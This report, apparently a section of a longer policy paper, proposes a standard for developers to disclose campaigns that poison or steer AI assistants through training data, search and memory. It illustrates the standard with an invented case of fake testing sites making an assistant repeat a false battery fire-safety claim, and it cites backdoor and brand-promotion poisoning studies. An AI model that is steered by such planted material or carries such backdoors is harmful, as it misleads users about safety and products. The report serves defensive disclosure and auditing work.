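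NVIDIA's blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes assigning CVE numbers to most attacks on models. It argues that these attacks exploit either the software around a model or properties that all models share, so a number would not help anyone fix a particular model. It allows one possible exception, for deliberate poisoning that gives a specific model a reproducible backdoor. That exception makes sense, because people who have downloaded the model need to know which file to stop using. But the exception would not help with a model that has been made to slightly prefer one brand.

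OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, and its policy excludes unwanted model behaviour. A poisoned ChatGPT would probably not qualify for a CVE number for both reasons. In CWE, the companion catalogue of weakness types, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four entries as of April 2026, none of them for poisoned training data.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate AI-CVE records with fields for the model, root cause, impact and severity. A developer could list a data problem as the root cause, but the record would have no field for the number of pages that got through.

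| Format | Intake | Measured effect | Remaining contamination | Best use for poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Optional short answer on training data | Harm only | No field, though there is one for action taken | Cases that hurt someone |
| ATLAS codes | None | None | None | Identifying the method |
| MITRE incident sharing | Affected components, with no dedicated count | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Private notices |
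| CVE list | None | None | Affected versions | Backdoored models that people download |
| AI-CVE proposal | Possibly under root cause | General impact and severity | Affected products | The same |

### A candidate standard

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that any such system involves. They include who reports to whom, how far a risk must have developed before it is reported, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The standard below illustrates how those choices might be made for poisoning and steering. Nobody has adopted it, and its numbers are based on judgement.

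Under the standard, a developer reports a campaign when material reached or targeted its systems and it has reason to think somebody planted that material on purpose. A thousand pages from one operator count as one campaign. If its filters blocked everything, the developer still sends other developers a private notice and adds the campaign to the total in its next transparency report. If anything got through, it also publishes an entry about the campaign.

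Each audience gets the information it can use, on the timetable worked out earlier for Halvern:

| Audience | What it receives | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | The addresses on their own sites | 3 days |
| Other developers | A private notice with domains and findings so far | 3 days |
| Affected users | A plain warning | 7 days |
| Government | Any report the law requires, and a complaint to a consumer agency if health or money is at risk | The legal deadline, or 7 days |
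| Vetted researchers | Test questions, relevant logs and anything withheld from the public | 30 days |
| The public | An entry in a permanent list | 30 days for search and memory, 90 for training data |

Every notice and entry has the same ten fields:

1. An identifier and the date of discovery
2. The method, with an ATLAS code and version if one fits
3. The highest level of evidence reached, given separately for training, search and memory
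4. The size of the attempt
5. Intake: how much the developer collected, how much passed its filters, and which models trained on it
6. Measured effect: the test, its date and sample size, and the results with and without the material
7. The clean-up, and what contamination remains
8. How many people received affected answers, as a range
9. Who was behind the campaign, and how strong the evidence is
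10. What the developer has withheld, and why

The developer can't leave a field blank. If it has no figure, it writes "none found" with the sample size, "not tested" with a reason, or "withheld". A small developer can therefore comply without running an expensive experiment, but it can't let readers assume that it ran one.

A developer may withhold personal data, exact filter settings and any backdoor trigger that still works. It may also withhold a list of domains for up to 90 days if the list would show the operator which domains the developer had missed. It may not withhold the level of evidence, the test results or the fact that users received altered answers. MITRE ATLAS advises organisations to limit the technical information they publish about their AI systems, because attackers can use it to choose targets and tailor attacks. This advice supports withholding filter settings, but it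 hardly justifies withholding the fact that 2% of answers on some subject were wrong.

Finally, a developer that learns a figure or accusation was wrong has 14 days to correct it. The developer leaves the original visible and sends the correction to everyone who received the original, so that other developers can unblock any wrongly listed websites.

### The Tarnwick campaign

Suppose Tarnwick, an invented company, makes home batteries that store solar power. On Monday 7 June 2027, a developer notices that its assistant has been citing a fire safety institute that doesn't seem to exist. The institute's website is one of 60 with the same design, all posing as independent testers. Their 4,200 pages praise Tarnwick, and many falsely claim its battery cannot catch fire.

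The developer finds that it collected 900 of the pages for training. Its filters removed 590, and the current model trained on the remaining 310.

On 8 June, the developer asks its assistant 100 questions about home batteries, five times each. Nine of the 500 answers cite the planted pages, and six of those nine repeat the fire claim. The developer blocks the 60 domains on 9 June and repeats the test the next day. One answer still cites a planted page, from an old copy stored in the developer's search index, but none repeats the claim. The developer can now send its private notice, though the training test takes until July.

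| Field | Private notice to other developers, 10 June | Public entry, 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 2027-014, found 7 June | The same |
| Method | Fake independent websites (AML.T0020 for the training part, with the ATLAS version) | Websites posing as independent testers of home batteries |
| Level of evidence | Search: answers changed. Training: material taken in. Memory: none found in 10,000 sampled entries | The same |
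| Size | 4,200 pages on 60 domains, list attached | 4,200 pages on 60 domains |
| Intake | 900 pages collected, 310 left after filtering, all used to train the current model | The same |
| Effect through search | Citations in 9 of 500 test answers on 8 June and 1 of 500 on 10 June. The fire claim appeared in 6, then 0 | The same, with half of the test questions |
| Effect through training | Not tested: experiment still running | No difference found between two small models trained with and without the 310 pages, with 2,000 answers from each. The test could have missed a difference of about one percentage point |
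| Clean-up and remaining contamination | Domains blocked. One page still in the search index. The current model trained on 310 pages | Stored copy deleted 11 June. Pages removed from the next model's data, but the current model trained on them |
| People affected | Count not finished | Between 1,000 and 5,000 real answers cited the pages. The developer warned those users on 14 June |
| Operator | A marketing agency registered 41 of the domains. No proof that Tarnwick knew | The agency, by name. The pages promote Tarnwick, which says it did not know about them |
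| Withheld | Filter settings | Filter settings; domain list until 5 September |

Another developer can search its own data for the 60 domains as soon as it receives the notice. The public entry should open with a sentence for people who own the battery, such as "If an assistant told you that Tarnwick's battery cannot catch fire, that was wrong."

The fall from nine citations to one is fairly good evidence that the block worked. If it had made no difference, each of the ten citations would have been equally likely to appear in either test. A split of nine to one, or a more lopsided one, would then happen about 2% of the time:

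2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because answers to the same question tend to cite the same pages. With only one citation in 500 answers, the true rate after the block could be as high as about 1%, so the developer should repeat the test later with more questions.

### Why 310 pages doesn't mean that the training attempt worked

Although 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, Tarnwick's 310 pages may not have been enough to steer one. That backdoor only made models write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, so the planted documents had almost no competition from ordinary text. Tarnwick's pages would have to change answers to ordinary questions about batteries, and the model was trained on many other pages on that subject.

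The pages are also a minute share of the training data. If each has 1,000 tokens and the model trained on 10 trillion, they account for about one token in 32 million:

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 310,000 ≈ 32,000,000

Graf and colleagues used a dose about 32,000 times as large to promote a brand, but tuning still removed most of the effect in their largest model.

However, the overall share can be misleading when a subject is obscure. If the training data had only 1,000 pages about fire safety in Tarnwick batteries, nearly a third of them would be planted. A large model might also retain rare facts that a small test model loses. For these reasons, the developer has to run a test, and in its entry it writes "no difference found" and gives the size of the difference the test could have missed.

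### How outsiders could check

Researchers can repeat a published test if the developer gives them the questions and the saved pages. Repeating the test would expose a false figure in the Tarnwick entry, but not a campaign the developer had left out.

An auditor with access to internal records could look for omissions. Platforms have sometimes recorded influence campaigns as spam, so the auditor should take a random sample of the cases the developer closed under labels such as "spam" or "low-quality pages". If 3 of 50 sampled cases should have triggered a report, and the developer closed 2,000 such cases that year, the auditor would estimate that about 120 of them should have been reported.

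3 ÷ 50 × 2,000 = 120 missing reports

With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 330. Even the low end would justify a larger audit.

Auditors could also plant test pages. They might make up ten products, leave a sealed description of the test with a third party, and then publish a small network of fake reviews for each product. If the developer normally reports half of such campaigns, the chance that it would report none of the ten is less than one in 1,000.

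If the developer reports none, the auditor can check its logs to see whether its detection was too weak to flag the pages, or whether it flagged them and broke the standard by not reporting them. This method puts false material on the live web, which the researchers who tested Reddit comments refused to do. The auditor should avoid health and politics, use product names that nobody would search for by accident, and remove the pages afterwards.

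Employees may know about a concealed case long before an auditor does. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined accept anonymous reports. MITRE's does not, although MITRE removes identifying details before sharing a report. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. For poisoning, an independent body could receive anonymous tips and compare them with the developer's notices and list of withheld campaigns.

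### Signs that the standard is failing

A small developer might truthfully report no campaigns. The same report from the developer of a large assistant would be hard to believe, since Microsoft found memory prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Readers also learn little from a list of campaigns if most of the effect fields are marked "not tested". Comparing developers' reports can help reveal omissions, because their crawlers visit much of the same web. If three developers report the Tarnwick pages and a fourth reports nothing, somebody should ask the fourth to search its data.

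A list that contained only foreign culprits would also be a bad sign. It could be honest but one-sided, because the developer's security team may be better at recognising Russian propaganda than battery marketing. But naming a foreign government carries little commercial risk, whereas a domestic company might be a customer or an advertiser. An auditor can check for this bias by looking for commercial campaigns that met the same trigger but were left out.

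A third sign is that the developer publishes entries only after press coverage. Every entry gives the date of discovery, so anyone can compare it with the dates of the first news story and of publication. One such entry means little, since journalists sometimes find a campaign first. But if the developer had known for months about nine of the last ten campaigns it disclosed, and published each entry within a week after a news story, the deadline isn't working.

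### The cost to small and open-weight developers

Reporting is a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. Suppose reporting each campaign takes three working days, and a developer with ten employees finds one a month. Reporting would then take 36 days a year, or about 1.6% of the company's working time. At a company with thousands of employees, the share would be negligible. Longpre and colleagues also warn that machine-readable reporting may favour large organisations, which have the resources to connect their systems to it.

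The standard should therefore require less from small developers. A small developer that receives the Tarnwick notice could search its data for the 60 domains, report how many pages it found, and mark the effect "not tested". Developers that build on another company's model could leave the training fields to that company and report only on their own search and memory features. Shared instructions would also help. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample procedure for detecting poisoned training data, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked work on such playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

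Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, can't see what most users ask or withdraw copies already downloaded, though outsiders can test the models directly. These developers should report on training data, list the affected versions, and mark the fields about search and users "not applicable" where other people run the model.

These developers also have reason to worry about unfair comparisons. If one publishes its training data, anyone can count the Tarnwick pages in it, while a closed rival can report a lower figure that nobody can check. Ranking developers by contamination would therefore penalize openness. It would be fairer to compare how many fields they have filled in and how well they tested the effect, and to audit the closed developers first.

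### Naming lawful businesses

Many companies that try to influence assistants are ordinary businesses, and some may have broken no law. If a developer names them publicly, they could lose customers and sue the developer. The developer could also accuse the wrong party. A marketing agency may have acted without its client's knowledge, or a company's rival may have planted clumsy fake reviews to get it into trouble.

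A developer can reduce these risks by reporting what it knows about the pages and leaving out motives. It can write "These pages promote Tarnwick's battery," which is true whoever paid for them. The developer should show the company its evidence at least seven days before publication and print a short reply from the company. It should apply the same standard of proof to a local business as to a foreign government.

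Leaving out the company's name is reasonable when the attempt had no effect, or when the evidence connecting it to the company is weak and users don't need the name. Microsoft's labels, such as "[health service]", would be enough in those cases if vetted researchers could see the full list. The Tarnwick case is different because the assistant repeated a false safety claim to users, and people can't protect themselves unless they know which battery the claim was about.

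The developer might still get something wrong. Suppose on 20 July Tarnwick produces invoices showing that an independent reseller hired the agency. The developer would have until 3 August to publish a correction and send it to everyone who received the private notice. The entry would still name Tarnwick, because owners still need to know about the fire risk, but it would also state that the reseller paid for the pages.
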